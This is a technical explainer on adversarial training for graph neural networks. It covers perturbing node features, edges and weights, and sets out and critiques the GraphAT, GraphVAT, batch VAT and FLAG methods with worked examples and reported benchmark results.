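# Adversarial training for graph neural networks: perturbing node features, graph structure and model weights

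## What is adversarial training on a graph, and what can be perturbed?

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model against the worst small disturbance that an optimiser can find. Each training step first searches, within a fixed limit, for the change that raises the model's error the most, then updates the weights to lower the error with that change in place. The method comes from image recognition, where the change alters the pixels too faintly for a person to notice.

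A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for linked data, such as papers that cite one another or users of a social network. It computes a representation of each item from its own features and those of its neighbours. Adversarial training can perturb a GNN's input features and weights, just as it can perturb an image classifier's pixels and weights, but it can also perturb the links between items. Researchers have developed training methods that perturb each of these three.

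Security is one motive for adversarial training on graphs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a credit-scoring system in which fraudsters fake connections to high-credit customers to evade fraud detection. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) describes a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts and edits them to change the model's prediction for another account. But a good share of the work on graphs uses the same methods to make models more accurate on ordinary data rather than to defend against attacks.

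### A graph, a layer and a small example

Researchers write a graph as two matrices. The feature matrix X has one row per node, and the adjacency matrix A has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. In Cora, a citation graph common in this literature, the nodes are 2,708 papers, the edges are 5,429 citation links, and each row of X is a bag-of-words vector with 1,433 entries. The task is node classification, which means predicting a label for each node when only some labels are known. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) trained a model on 20 labelled papers from each of Cora's seven classes, about 5% of the graph, and used it to label other papers.

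Their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is the standard simple GNN. It is also the usual backbone in studies of adversarial training, that is, the architecture to which researchers apply a training method. One layer computes

H = σ(ÂXW)

which is easiest to read from the right. XW multiplies every node's features by a matrix of trainable weights. Multiplying by  replaces each node's result with a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours. The function σ is a simple nonlinearity, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero. To build Â, Kipf and Welling add a self-loop to every node, so that a node counts among its own neighbours, and then rescale by degree: the entry for a linked pair i and j is 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where d is a node's number of edges with the self-loop included. Nothing in  is trainable. With two layers, the common choice, a prediction depends on everything within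 two steps of the node.

A three-node graph is enough to show what a perturbation does. The nodes form a path 1–2–3 with self-loops, and each has a single feature, with values 1.0, 0.2 and −0.6 in that order. The model replaces the GCN's degree weights with a plain mean over a node and its neighbours, a rule that Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017) describe in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* as nearly equivalent to the GCN's. The model has a weight of 1, a bias of 0 and no nonlinearity, and the sign of a node's score determines its class. Node 2's score is the mean of all three features, (1.0 + 0.2 − 0.6)/3 = 0.2. Nodes 1 and 3 each have only node 2 as a neighbour, so their scores are (1.0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 and (0.2 − 0.6)/2 = −0.2. Only node 2 is labelled, and its true class is positive, so the model starts out correct.

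### A maximum inside the minimum

Ordinary training looks for weights W that minimise a loss L, which adds up a penalty for each labelled node according to how badly the model predicts it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a maximisation inside that minimisation:

min over W of [ max over δ in S of L(W; data + δ) ]

Here δ is the change and S is the set of permitted changes. The inner problem is to attack a given model, and the outer problem is to train a model that withstands the attack. The formula is attractive because it guarantees that no change in S fools the model if the worst loss over S is small. This guarantee covers only changes in S, and in practice it depends on how well the search finds the maximum.

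On a graph the maximum can run over a change to X, to A or to W:

| Perturbation | Objective | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | min over W, max over ΔX, of L(W; X + ΔX, A) | a norm: the change stays within a radius ε |
| Structure | min over W, max over ΔA, of L(W; X, A + ΔA) | a number of edge flips |
| Weight | min over W, max over ΔW, of L(W + ΔW; X, A) | a norm, often relative to the size of each layer's weights |

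*Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents the same additions side by side. Some methods combine them. *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting* (Zhang, Jiang and Tang, 2026) maximises over features and edges together, limiting the norm of the feature change and capping the number of edge flips at a fraction of the existing edges. The outer minimisation fits only a small set of added parameters and keeps the weights of a pre-trained GNN frozen, so adversarial training still applies when a GNN isn't trained from scratch.

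### One gradient step, or many

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so the methods approximate it with gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to the features gives the direction in which to change each entry of X to raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, which requires the least computation. It moves every entry once, by the full allowance ε, in the direction that raises the loss.

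δ = ε · sign(∇L)

For a linear classifier, such as logistic regression or the three-node model, this single step gives the exact worst case under a per-entry limit. Node 2's loss rises as its score falls, and the score has slope 1/3 in each of the three features, so the step lowers each feature by ε. With ε = 0.25 the features become 0.75, −0.05 and −0.85, and node 2's score becomes −0.05, so the model misclassifies it. Any ε below 0.2 would have left the class unchanged.

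In a deep network, the gradient changes as the perturbation grows, so the gradient at the starting point can be a poor guide. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and projects the perturbation back into the permitted set whenever a step takes it outside. In the example, with steps of 0.1 and the same limit of 0.25, node 2's score falls to 0.1 and then to 0. A third full step would lower each feature by 0.3 in total, so the projection cuts that back to 0.25 and the score ends at −0.05, the same score the one-step method reached. PGD is slower because every step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, and all the steps together produce only one weight update.

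How close PGD comes to the true worst case has to be tested empirically. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This is decent evidence for small, continuous changes to pixels, but it doesn't cover graph edges, which are either present or absent.

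### How the three perturbations differ

The scores of all three nodes, after each kind of change, bring out what a single score for node 2 hides.

| Change | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Every feature lowered by 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| Edge 1–2 deleted | 1.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Edge 2–3 deleted | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Edge 1–3 added | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
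| Bias lowered by 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.05 | −0.45 |

Feature changes can be arbitrarily small, and their effects spread to other nodes. Lowering node 1's feature by 0.75 while leaving the other two features alone again drops node 2 to −0.05, although node 2's own feature and edges are unchanged. Zügner and colleagues use the term influencer attack for an attack that reaches its target only through other nodes. *Graph Adversarial Training* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same effect on a four-node graph, where perturbing nodes 1, 2 and 4 also makes the prediction for node 3 wrong. Adversarial training as developed for images treats examples as independent of one another, and Feng and colleagues set out to fix this shortcoming.

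Many real node features are not continuous, so treating them as continuous can produce values that no real node could have. For example, a bag-of-words entry may record only whether a word occurs, and lowering it from 1 to 0.75 then has no meaning. The  size of the perturbation, ε, is also hard to choose. For images, researchers can keep ε small enough that people don't notice the change, but Kong, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs* that node features have no established threshold of that kind, so ε has to be chosen by rules of thumb. These problems matter little when the perturbation serves only to improve training, but they matter more when it is presented as a model of what an attacker could do.

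An edge is either present or absent, so a structure perturbation adds or deletes whole edges, and each such change is called a flip. The table lists the three possible flips on the path. Deleting edge 1–2 removes node 2's only positive neighbour and changes its score from 0.2 to −0.2, which is further than the feature attack moved it. Deleting edge 2–3 makes node 2 safer. Adding edge 1–3 doesn't affect node 2 but moves node 3 into the other class. A path with two edges exaggerates the damage one flip can do, though perhaps by less than one might think, since most nodes in Cora-ML, a citation graph related to Cora, have fewer than three edges, according to Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*.

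Trying every flip works for three nodes but soon becomes impractical as the graph grows. A graph of N nodes has N(N − 1)/2 possible flips, about 3.7 million for Cora, and the attacker may choose any combination within the budget. The attacker also can't apply a gradient step directly, because it would change edges by fractions, and an edge can only be present or absent. In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) let each flip take any value between 0 and 1 during the search, which makes PGD usable, and then sampled whole flips from the result.

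Weight perturbation changes parameters that all the nodes share. Lowering the bias by 0.25 changes node 2's predicted class, and it also moves node 1 towards the boundary and node 3 away from it. With labels on all three nodes, a search for the worst bias would have to weigh these effects against each other. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020), which introduced the technique for image classifiers, describes an input perturbation as a "local" worst case, found for one example at a time, and a weight perturbation as a "global" one, found for many examples at once. The method limits the change to a fraction of each layer's norm. In a network with the usual nonlinearity, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output the same, so an absolute limit would mean different things for networks that compute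 the same function.

The bias and feature rows of the table are identical only because the example shifts every feature by the same amount. This shifts every mean by that amount, as a change of bias does. No change of bias could reproduce the attack on node 1's feature alone.

A weight perturbation also doesn't represent a realistic attack, since someone able to rewrite a model's weights could break the model outright and would have no reason to stay within a small radius. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Improves Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Bojchevski and Huang, 2022) extends the method to GNNs and uses it to look for a flat minimum, a setting of the weights around which the loss rises slowly. Image experiments and some theory link flat minima to better results on unseen data.

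### When the attacker acts, and what the model has already seen

Attacks on features and edges can happen before or after training. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the graph after training, and the model's weights stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the graph first, and the model then trains on the damaged graph. For example, a fraudster who adds fake links to get past a bank's existing model is attempting evasion, while one who adds them before the bank next retrains is poisoning the data. The min-max objective fits evasion because the perturbation is chosen in response to the weights, whereas in poisoning the weights are learned after the perturbation. Xu and colleagues treat both as attacks, one on a model with fixed weights and one on a model that can retrain in response. They show that the second problem resembles adversarial training in form but is not equivalent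 to it.

Evasion and poisoning can overlap on graphs because of how researchers usually set up node classification. In the transductive setting, the training graph includes the test nodes with their features and edges but without their labels, as in Kipf and Welling's use of Cora. In the inductive setting, the test nodes are absent until test time, as with new posts on Reddit, one of the cases for which Hamilton and colleagues designed their method. Zügner and colleagues argue that in a transductive problem an attack on the test data is also an attack on the training data, because the model trains on both, and that a realistic attack must therefore survive retraining.

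For a long time, work on adversarial training combined the transductive setting with evasion. The model trains on the clean graph, including the test nodes, and the attacker then alters that same graph. Gosch and colleagues show that a model can do well on such a test by memorising the clean graph.

Studies report clean accuracy, the share of test nodes that the model labels correctly on the unaltered graph, and robust accuracy, the share it labels correctly after an attacker has altered the graph. In the inductive experiments of Gosch and colleagues on Cora, an ordinary GCN with no defence had a clean accuracy of 79.9%. An attack with a budget of 10% of the edges around the targeted nodes reduced accuracy to 59.1%, and a budget of 25% reduced it to 44.1%. A second attack with the same overall budgets, but a cap on the changes around any one node, reduced it to 60.8% and 47.9%. Robust accuracy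 therefore depends on the attack used, and a weak attack makes any model appear more robust than it is.

### Two aims under one name

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues showed both uses of adversarial training on handwritten digits. As a defence, it cut the error on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network was still highly confident in its remaining mistakes. As a regulariser, which reduces overfitting, it cut the error on ordinary test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. The defensive gain was far larger, and the method became known for it.

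The two aims do not always go together. Kong and colleagues note a common belief, drawn from work on images, that adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean data, but they also cite reports of gains in language tasks. They conjecture that the effect depends on whether the inputs are continuous, like pixels, or discrete, like words and many node features. If they are right, adversarial training is a promising way to improve accuracy on graphs, even when security is not a concern.

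Adversarial training on graphs can aim for higher accuracy on unperturbed data (clean accuracy) or for robustness to attack, and the aim roughly depends on what is perturbed. Kong and colleagues perturb features to improve clean accuracy. Feng and colleagues also perturb features, and although they aim for both robustness and generalisation, their main result is a gain in clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues perturb edges and measure robustness to an attacker who does the same, while trying to preserve clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues perturb weights and report both clean accuracy and robustness. A gain in clean accuracy from feature perturbation is therefore no evidence that a model would withstand changes to the graph's edges, and training against edge flips may not improve accuracy on an unperturbed graph.

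## How does GraphAT use the graph when it perturbs node features?

Feng and colleagues introduced GraphAT (graph adversarial training) in 2019. As far as they knew, nobody had built graph structure into adversarial training. They expected GNNs to be more fragile than networks that treat each example separately, because perturbations spread between neighbours.

Much of machine learning on graphs relies on smoothness, the assumption that linked nodes tend to share a label and should receive similar predictions. Some older methods enforce it by penalising the sum of squared differences between linked nodes' predictions. A GCN gets a similar effect by averaging over neighbours. GraphAT perturbs each node's features to break this smoothness, making the node's prediction disagree with its neighbours' predictions as much as possible, then adjusts the weights to shrink that disagreement.

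### The objective, term by term

Write f(xᵢ) for the model's prediction at node i, a probability for each class. GraphAT solves

min over W of [ L(W) + β · Σᵢ Σⱼ d( f(xᵢ + rᵢ), f(xⱼ) ) ]

L(W) is the GCN's ordinary training loss, which covers the labelled nodes and includes a small penalty on large weights. The double sum is the graph adversarial regulariser, where i runs over every node in the graph and j over the neighbours of i. The function d measures how far apart two predictions are. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they separate. β sets the strength of the regulariser relative to the ordinary loss.

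The perturbation rᵢ comes from a separate maximisation with the weights held fixed:

rᵢ = the r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε that maximises Σⱼ d( f(xᵢ + r), f(xⱼ) )

Unlike the standard min-max objective, GraphAT keeps the ordinary loss on clean data and adds an adversarial term to it. It also chooses perturbations that maximise disagreement between neighbours instead of error on the true label. Because choosing perturbations this way requires no labels, GraphAT can also perturb unlabelled nodes, which make up about 95% of the nodes in Cora.

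The three-node path from the previous section shows how GraphAT differs from the earlier label-based attack. The nodes' scores were 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2, and for simplicity d can be the squared difference between two scores. Node 1's only neighbour is node 2, so the worst perturbation raises node 1's feature. With ε = 0.25, this raises node 1's score from 0.6 to 0.725 and widens its gap to node 2 from 0.4 to 0.525. For node 3, the worst perturbation lowers the score from −0.2 to −0.325. The label-based attack lowered all three features, whereas GraphAT moves the end nodes' scores away from node 2's regardless of their labels, and training then pulls them back. This helps if all three nodes belong to one class, but if node 3 is negative and node 2 positive, training pulls node 3's score in the wrong direction.

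### One gradient step

The maximisation has no closed-form solution for a neural network, so Feng and colleagues approximate it with a straight line. Let D(r) be node i's total disagreement with its neighbours after a perturbation r, and let g be the gradient of D at r = 0. For small r,

D(r) ≈ D(0) + g·r

D(0) doesn't depend on r, so only g·r matters. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives g·r ≤ ‖g‖‖r‖ ≤ ε‖g‖, and r reaches this upper limit when it points along g and has length ε. Hence

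rᵢ ≈ ε · g/‖g‖

The same argument gives the fast gradient sign method if the limit is on each entry of the perturbation instead of its total length. Unlike the sign step, GraphAT's step moves a feature further if the disagreement is more sensitive to it.

In the example, node 2's score of 0.2 lies exactly halfway between its neighbours' scores of 0.6 and −0.2, so their contributions to the gradient cancel and g is zero. The formula then gives no direction for node 2, although moving it either way would increase the total squared disagreement. Exact ties like this should be rare on real graphs.

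The regulariser also has little effect early in training. An untrained GCN gives nearly the same uninformative prediction for every node, so predictions for neighbouring nodes hardly differ. Feng and colleagues found that the ordinary loss was about 100,000 times larger than the regulariser in the first epochs (passes over the training data).

### Sampling neighbours

Nodes can have anywhere from one neighbour to dozens, so GraphAT samples only K neighbours per node to keep the calculation manageable. Feng and colleagues got the best results with K at 1 or 2. They also compared four ways of sampling: uniformly, in favour of well-connected neighbours, in favour of poorly connected ones, and by PageRank, a measure of how central a node is. Accuracy ranged from 82.4% to 83.1% on Cora and from 72.6% to 73.8% on Citeseer, another citation graph. PageRank sampling gave the highest accuracy on Cora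 but the lowest on Citeseer. Feng and colleagues chose uniform sampling because it needs no extra computation.

### GraphVAT and the vanishing gradient

GraphVAT adds a second regulariser, which encourages stable predictions at each node separately. It comes from *Virtual Adversarial Training* by Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), who wanted adversarial training that works without labels. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) uses the model's current prediction in place of the missing label and looks for the small perturbation that changes this prediction most. On handwritten digits with only 100 labelled examples, Miyato and colleagues measured an error of 1.36% with VAT and 6.81% with random perturbations. Node classification usually has few labels as well, which makes VAT attractive for graphs. *Virtual Adversarial Training on Graph Convolutional Networks in Node Classification* (2019)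 applied it to GCNs because they otherwise learn their weights only from labelled nodes.

The added term in GraphVAT is

α · Σᵢ d( f(xᵢ + rᵢ′), ỹᵢ )

where ỹᵢ is the true label for a labelled node and the model's own current prediction for an unlabelled one. The perturbation rᵢ′ maximises the same divergence within its own limit ε′. For a labelled node the one-step formula works as before. For an unlabelled node it fails every time. At r = 0 the model compares its prediction with itself, so the divergence is zero, which is the lowest value it can take. The slope at the bottom of a valley is zero in every direction, so the gradient carries no information about which way is steepest further out.

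Miyato and colleagues turn to curvature instead. Near r = 0,

D(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr

where D(r) is now the divergence from the current prediction and H is the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives. Among all perturbations of a given length, this is largest when r points along the dominant eigenvector of H, the direction in which the valley curves up most sharply. Computing H outright is impractical. For the features of a single Cora paper it would have about two million entries.

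Power iteration finds the direction by starting from a random unit vector v, replacing v with Hv, rescaling it to length 1 and repeating. Each multiplication stretches the part of v that lies along the dominant eigenvector more than the rest. Suppose H has two eigenvalues, 4 and 1, and v starts with components 0.6 and 0.8 along their eigenvectors. One round gives 2.4 and 0.8, or 0.95 and 0.32 after rescaling. A second round, also rescaled, gives 0.997 and 0.08.

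This can be done without computing H, because the product Hv is approximately the change in the gradient between r = 0 and a nearby point ξv, divided by the tiny number ξ. The gradient at r = 0 is zero, so only the gradient at ξv remains, and rescaling removes the division by ξ. The algorithm therefore moves a small distance from r = 0 in a random direction, computes the gradient there and rescales it to length ε′. Miyato and colleagues found that one round was enough for good results on image benchmarks, and GraphVAT also uses one.

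### Accuracy on three graphs

Feng and colleagues trained the same two-layer GCN in four ways. GCN-VAT uses only the VAT term, GraphAT uses only the graph term, and GraphVAT uses both. The datasets were Cora, Citeseer (3,312 papers in six classes) and NELL. NELL is a graph of 65,755 nodes built from a knowledge base, with 210 classes and labels on about one node in a thousand. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

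| Training | Citeseer | Cora | NELL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 69.3 | 81.4 | 61.2 |
| GCN-VAT | 72.4 | 79.3 | 63.3 |
| GraphAT | 73.4 | 82.5 | 62.3 |
| GraphVAT | 73.7 | 82.6 | 64.7 |

GraphAT outperforms the plain GCN by 4.1 points on Citeseer and by 1.1 on each of the other graphs. GraphVAT, which adds the VAT term to GraphAT, scores about the same as GraphAT on the citation graphs but 2.4 points higher on NELL. The paper's abstract reports a 4.51% improvement for GraphAT, but that figure is GraphVAT's average relative gain. In absolute terms, the average gain is about 3 points for GraphVAT and about 2 for GraphAT.

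VAT alone does better than GraphAT only on NELL, and Feng and colleagues suspect that the graph's structure is responsible. NELL has 9,891 entity nodes and 55,864 relation nodes, and every edge joins an entity to a relation. Only entities have word descriptions and labels. An entity's neighbours are all relation nodes, whose predictions carry little information about the entity's class, so perturbing the entity to make its prediction differ from theirs is not very useful. Feng and colleagues add that GraphAT may still help a little by making the predictions for entities that share a relation node more similar. The explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

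NELL also needed more careful tuning. In an earlier version of their paper, Feng and colleagues fixed β and K at 1 and tuned only ε. Accuracy remained good on the citation graphs but was 45.4% on NELL, far below that of the plain GCN. The regulariser was much larger on NELL, perhaps because of the many classes, and lowering β to 0.01 or 0.1 restored satisfactory accuracy. The later version omits the NELL result and concludes from the citation graphs that tuning ε alone is sufficient.

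Feng and colleagues also split the nodes by number of neighbours. GraphVAT improved on the GCN most consistently for nodes with one or two neighbours, by 5.45% on average. It failed to improve on the GCN for nodes with six or more neighbours on Cora and NELL. They suggest that, on NELL, the GCN already underfits these nodes, so further regularisation makes matters worse, but they offer no explanation for Cora. A node with few neighbours gets little help from averaging, so it makes sense that an extra constraint would help it more. But this comparison used only GraphVAT, so we can't separate the effect of the graph term from that of the VAT term.

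### How firm are the gains?

The paper reports a single accuracy for each method on each graph, without repeated runs or standard deviations. The Cora and Citeseer test sets contain 1,000 papers each, so GraphAT's gain on Cora is 11 papers, a difference that changing the random seed can easily produce. The gain on Citeseer is much harder to attribute to chance.

Tuning may account for some of the difference in performance, though. Feng and colleagues searched over 90 combinations of ε, β and K for GraphAT, while on the citation graphs the plain GCN kept its published settings. They also switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, because GraphAT trained more stably without it. They nevertheless describe graph adversarial training as the only difference between GraphVAT and the GCN. They don't report results for a GCN trained without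 dropout, which would have shown how much this change matters.

Dropout matters even more for the comparison with VAT. On Cora, GCN-VAT scored 2.1 points below the plain GCN, but the commands that Feng, He and colleagues published with their code set dropout to zero for GCN-VAT too. Other researchers who kept the GCN's usual dropout found that VAT improved accuracy on Cora, as described below. GraphAT's advantage over VAT on that graph may therefore come largely from a weak baseline rather than from the graph term.

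GraphAT's accuracy gains don't seem to come only from making neighbours' predictions more similar. If they did, accuracy should rise most where agreement rises most. On the test nodes, GraphAT reduced the average divergence between linked nodes' predictions from 0.345 to 0.308 on Cora, about 11%, but only from 0.132 to 0.127 on Citeseer, about 4%. Yet accuracy rose far more on Citeseer, though two graphs are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

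### A test against its own perturbations

Feng and colleagues present robustness as a main goal but report only one test of it. They added graph adversarial perturbations with ε = 0.01 to the features and measured the relative fall in accuracy. On Citeseer, the GCN lost 21.1% of its accuracy and GraphAT lost 4.1%. In absolute terms, the GCN's accuracy fell from 69.3% to about 55%, while GraphAT's fell from 73.4% to about 70%. On Cora, the relative losses were 6.6% for the GCN and 1.6% for GraphAT.

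GraphAT learned to resist the kind of perturbation it had trained on, but this effect is narrow. The test used the same single-step method as training, and that method aims to create disagreement between neighbours rather than wrong labels. An attacker who wants misclassifications would target the labels directly and take many steps. The paper didn't test such an attack, or any attack on edges.

The earlier version of the paper also reports this test on NELL, where GraphAT gave almost no protection. The GCN lost 54.8% of its accuracy and GraphAT lost 53.7%. The later version omits this result too. The loss on NELL fits the explanation about relation nodes, since training a node to agree with uninformative neighbours shouldn't make it much more stable.

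### Where the method applies

All these experiments are transductive, so the regulariser acts directly on the test nodes. On the citation graphs, the model trains on 20 labels per class, with 500 more labelled papers for choosing settings. A method that draws extra training signal from unlabelled nodes is likely to show its largest gains under these conditions. The paper doesn't address whether it would help as much with plentiful labels or with nodes that arrive after training. Small citation graphs were the normal benchmarks in 2019, but Kong and colleagues, who later developed the feature-perturbation method FLAG, cite several critiques of such datasets for their small size and arbitrary splits.

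The regulariser also depends on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a label. On a heterophilous graph, where linked nodes mostly have different labels, a correct model predicts different labels across most edges, and GraphAT penalises it for doing so. Citation graphs are homophilous, so this problem hardly shows up in the original results, but a 2025 rerun by Yang and colleagues on heterophilous graphs suggests that it can be severe.

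### Batch virtual adversarial training

GraphAT adds a term for neighbours, whereas Deng, Dong and Zhu kept the VAT term in *Batch Virtual Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) and changed how the perturbations are computed. They were concerned that perturbations for different nodes interfere with each other.

The worst perturbation for one node changes the features of every node in its receptive field, which is the set of nodes the GCN uses for its prediction. In a two-layer GCN, these are the nodes within two steps. GCNs usually train on the whole graph at once, so the algorithm computes perturbations for all nodes together, and the perturbations add up wherever receptive fields overlap. The sum may exceed the limit ε, and it is generally not the worst case for any particular node.

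The three-node path shows both effects. Node 1's score is the average of features 1 and 2, so its worst perturbation of length ε changes both features by about 0.71ε in the same direction. Node 3's worst perturbation changes features 2 and 3 in the same way. The curvature is the same in both directions, so VAT's random starting vector determines whether each perturbation raises or lowers the features. If node 1's perturbation lowers them and node 3's raises them, the two cancel at node 2, and node 1's score moves only half as far as intended. If both lower them, feature 2 falls by about 1.41ε, and the total change in node 1's receptive field has a length of about 1.58ε, well over the limit of ε.

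Deng and colleagues propose two remedies. One, sample-based batch VAT (S-BVAT), picks a node at random, excludes every node within four steps of it (for a two-layer GCN), and repeats this with the remaining nodes until it has picked 100. Because the receptive fields of these nodes don't overlap, one backward pass can compute a perturbation for each node without interference from the others. However, each training step regularises only 100 nodes.

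Optimisation-based batch VAT, or O-BVAT, keeps all the nodes and lets the perturbations overlap, but takes the overlap into account. It treats the changes to all features as a single matrix R and searches for the R that maximises

(average divergence over all nodes) − γ‖R‖²

using ten gradient steps. The penalty γ‖R‖² discourages large perturbations but sets no hard limit.

Deng and colleagues tested VAT, S-BVAT and O-BVAT on an ordinary GCN trained on Cora. The perturbations from S-BVAT and O-BVAT both changed the predictions more than VAT's did. This supports their account of interference, although O-BVAT's soft penalty makes it hard to know whether its perturbations were better directed or just larger.

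They then trained GCNs on four graphs, including PubMed, a third citation graph, and averaged the results of ten runs with different random seeds. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations. The plain GCN's figures come from Kipf and Welling.

| Training | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | NELL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.5 | 70.3 | 79.0 | 66.0 |
| Random perturbations | 82.3 ± 2.0 | 71.4 ± 1.9 | 79.2 ± 0.6 | 65.9 ± 1.0 |
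| VAT | 82.8 ± 0.8 | 73.0 ± 0.7 | 79.5 ± 0.3 | 66.0 ± 1.1 |
| S-BVAT | 83.4 ± 0.6 | 73.1 ± 1.3 | 79.6 ± 0.5 | 66.0 ± 0.9 |
| O-BVAT | 83.6 ± 0.5 | 74.0 ± 0.6 | 79.9 ± 0.4 | 67.1 ± 0.6 |

O-BVAT has the highest average on every graph, but plain VAT accounts for much of the gain on the citation graphs, including 2.7 of the 3.7 points on Citeseer. Dealing with interference adds between 0.4 and 1.1 points over VAT, roughly one or two standard deviations. Deng and colleagues write that all three methods beat the plain GCN by a large margin on all four graphs, but on NELL, VAT and S-BVAT only match it.

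The training loss also contains a term that rewards confident predictions, which the original GCN lacks. In tests on Cora with weights for this term down to zero, validation accuracy stayed high over a wide range, so the term probably isn't the main source of the improvement there.

In these experiments, VAT reaches 82.8% on Cora, slightly above GraphAT's 82.5%. Feng and colleagues measured only 79.3% for VAT. On NELL, the plain GCN reaches 66.0%, higher than GraphVAT's 64.7%. The two groups prepared NELL with different numbers of features and classes, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, their plain GCN results on NELL differ by nearly five points, which is more than any gain either group reports on that graph.

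GraphAT's perturbations may also interfere with one another. It generates them all in one backward pass and evaluates them in one forward pass, so a node's neighbours change at the same time as the node. Neither group tested whether this weakens GraphAT. The same interaction complicates theoretical work on adversarial training for GCNs. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Cao, Li and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much worse a GCN can do under attack on new data than on its training data. For feature attacks, that limit grows exponentially with the number of layers, though this doesn't show that deep GCNs actually do that badly.

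Deng and colleagues tested robustness much as Feng and colleagues did. Models trained with S-BVAT or O-BVAT changed their predictions less than an ordinary GCN did under perturbations from the same algorithm. Deng and colleagues did not try an attack aimed at causing wrong labels.

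## How does FLAG raise accuracy by perturbing node features?

FLAG (Free Large-scale Adversarial Augmentation on Graphs) perturbs node features to make a GNN more accurate on clean data, rather than to defend it against attackers. Kong and colleagues released it in 2020 and published it at CVPR in 2022. They treat adversarial perturbation as data augmentation, which enlarges a training set with altered copies of its examples. Image researchers do this by flipping and cropping photographs, but those operations don't apply to node features such as bag-of-words vectors. A small change along the gradient works for any numerical features.

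FLAG trains only on the ordinary loss at the labelled nodes, computed with perturbed features. Unlike GraphAT, it has no term for disagreement between neighbours. GraphAT and batch VAT combine a clean loss with an adversarial one, which Kong and colleagues estimate at least doubles the GPU memory they need. The extra memory matters a great deal on a graph with millions of nodes, though little on Cora.

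### One weight update

FLAG first adds random noise to every entry of the feature matrix, drawn uniformly between −α and α, where α is the step size. It then makes M passes through the network, with M = 3 in all of FLAG's reported results. Each backward pass gives a gradient for the features and a gradient for the weights. FLAG uses the feature gradient immediately, moving each entry of the perturbation by α in the direction that raises the loss, and stores the weight gradient. After the last pass, it averages the stored gradients and updates the weights once:

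δ₀ = random noise between −α and α

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + α · sign(∇L with respect to δₜ)

W ← W − τ · (average of ∇L with respect to W at δ₀, …, δ_M₋₁)

Here τ is the learning rate. The weights don't change until the last line, so all M gradients belong to the same model.

On the three-node path with α = 0.1, starting noise of 0.06, −0.03 and 0.03 raises node 2's score from 0.2 to 0.22. Each of the next two steps lowers every feature by 0.1, bringing the score to 0.12 and then 0.02. FLAG averages the weight gradients from all three perturbations. The first is pure noise, so a third of the training signal comes from random rather than adversarial changes.

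### How FLAG differs from PGD and "free" training

Three-step PGD would continue to a score of −0.08 and train only on that point. It obtains weight gradients along the way with almost no extra computation, but discards them.

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses these discarded gradients. Its "free" training updates both the weights and the perturbation on every backward pass. Each pass allows only one perturbation step, so the method trains on the same batch m times in a row and divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total computation constant. The final perturbation for one batch is the starting point for the next.

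On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, "free" training with m = 8 took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD. The resulting model correctly labelled 46.8% of images under a 20-step attack, slightly more than PGD's 45.8%, but its clean accuracy was 86.0%, well below the 95.0% of ordinary training. "Free" training was designed as a fast defence, and Kong and colleagues borrowed from it to raise accuracy instead. It is still used for defence, and *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, includes it as a baseline.

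| Method | Passes per weight update | What the weights train on |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with M steps | M + 1 | the final perturbation |
| "Free" training | 1 | each perturbation in turn, with an update after each |
| FLAG | M | all M perturbations, with one update at the end |

"Free" training computes each perturbation to raise the loss at the current weights, but by the time the model trains on it, the weights have changed. The perturbation may no longer raise the loss much at the new weights, especially when the steps are large. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) call this the "stale gradient" problem in *FreeLB*. It doesn't arise in the three-node example, because lowering the features is the worst direction for any positive weight, but in a deep network the worst direction can change with every update.

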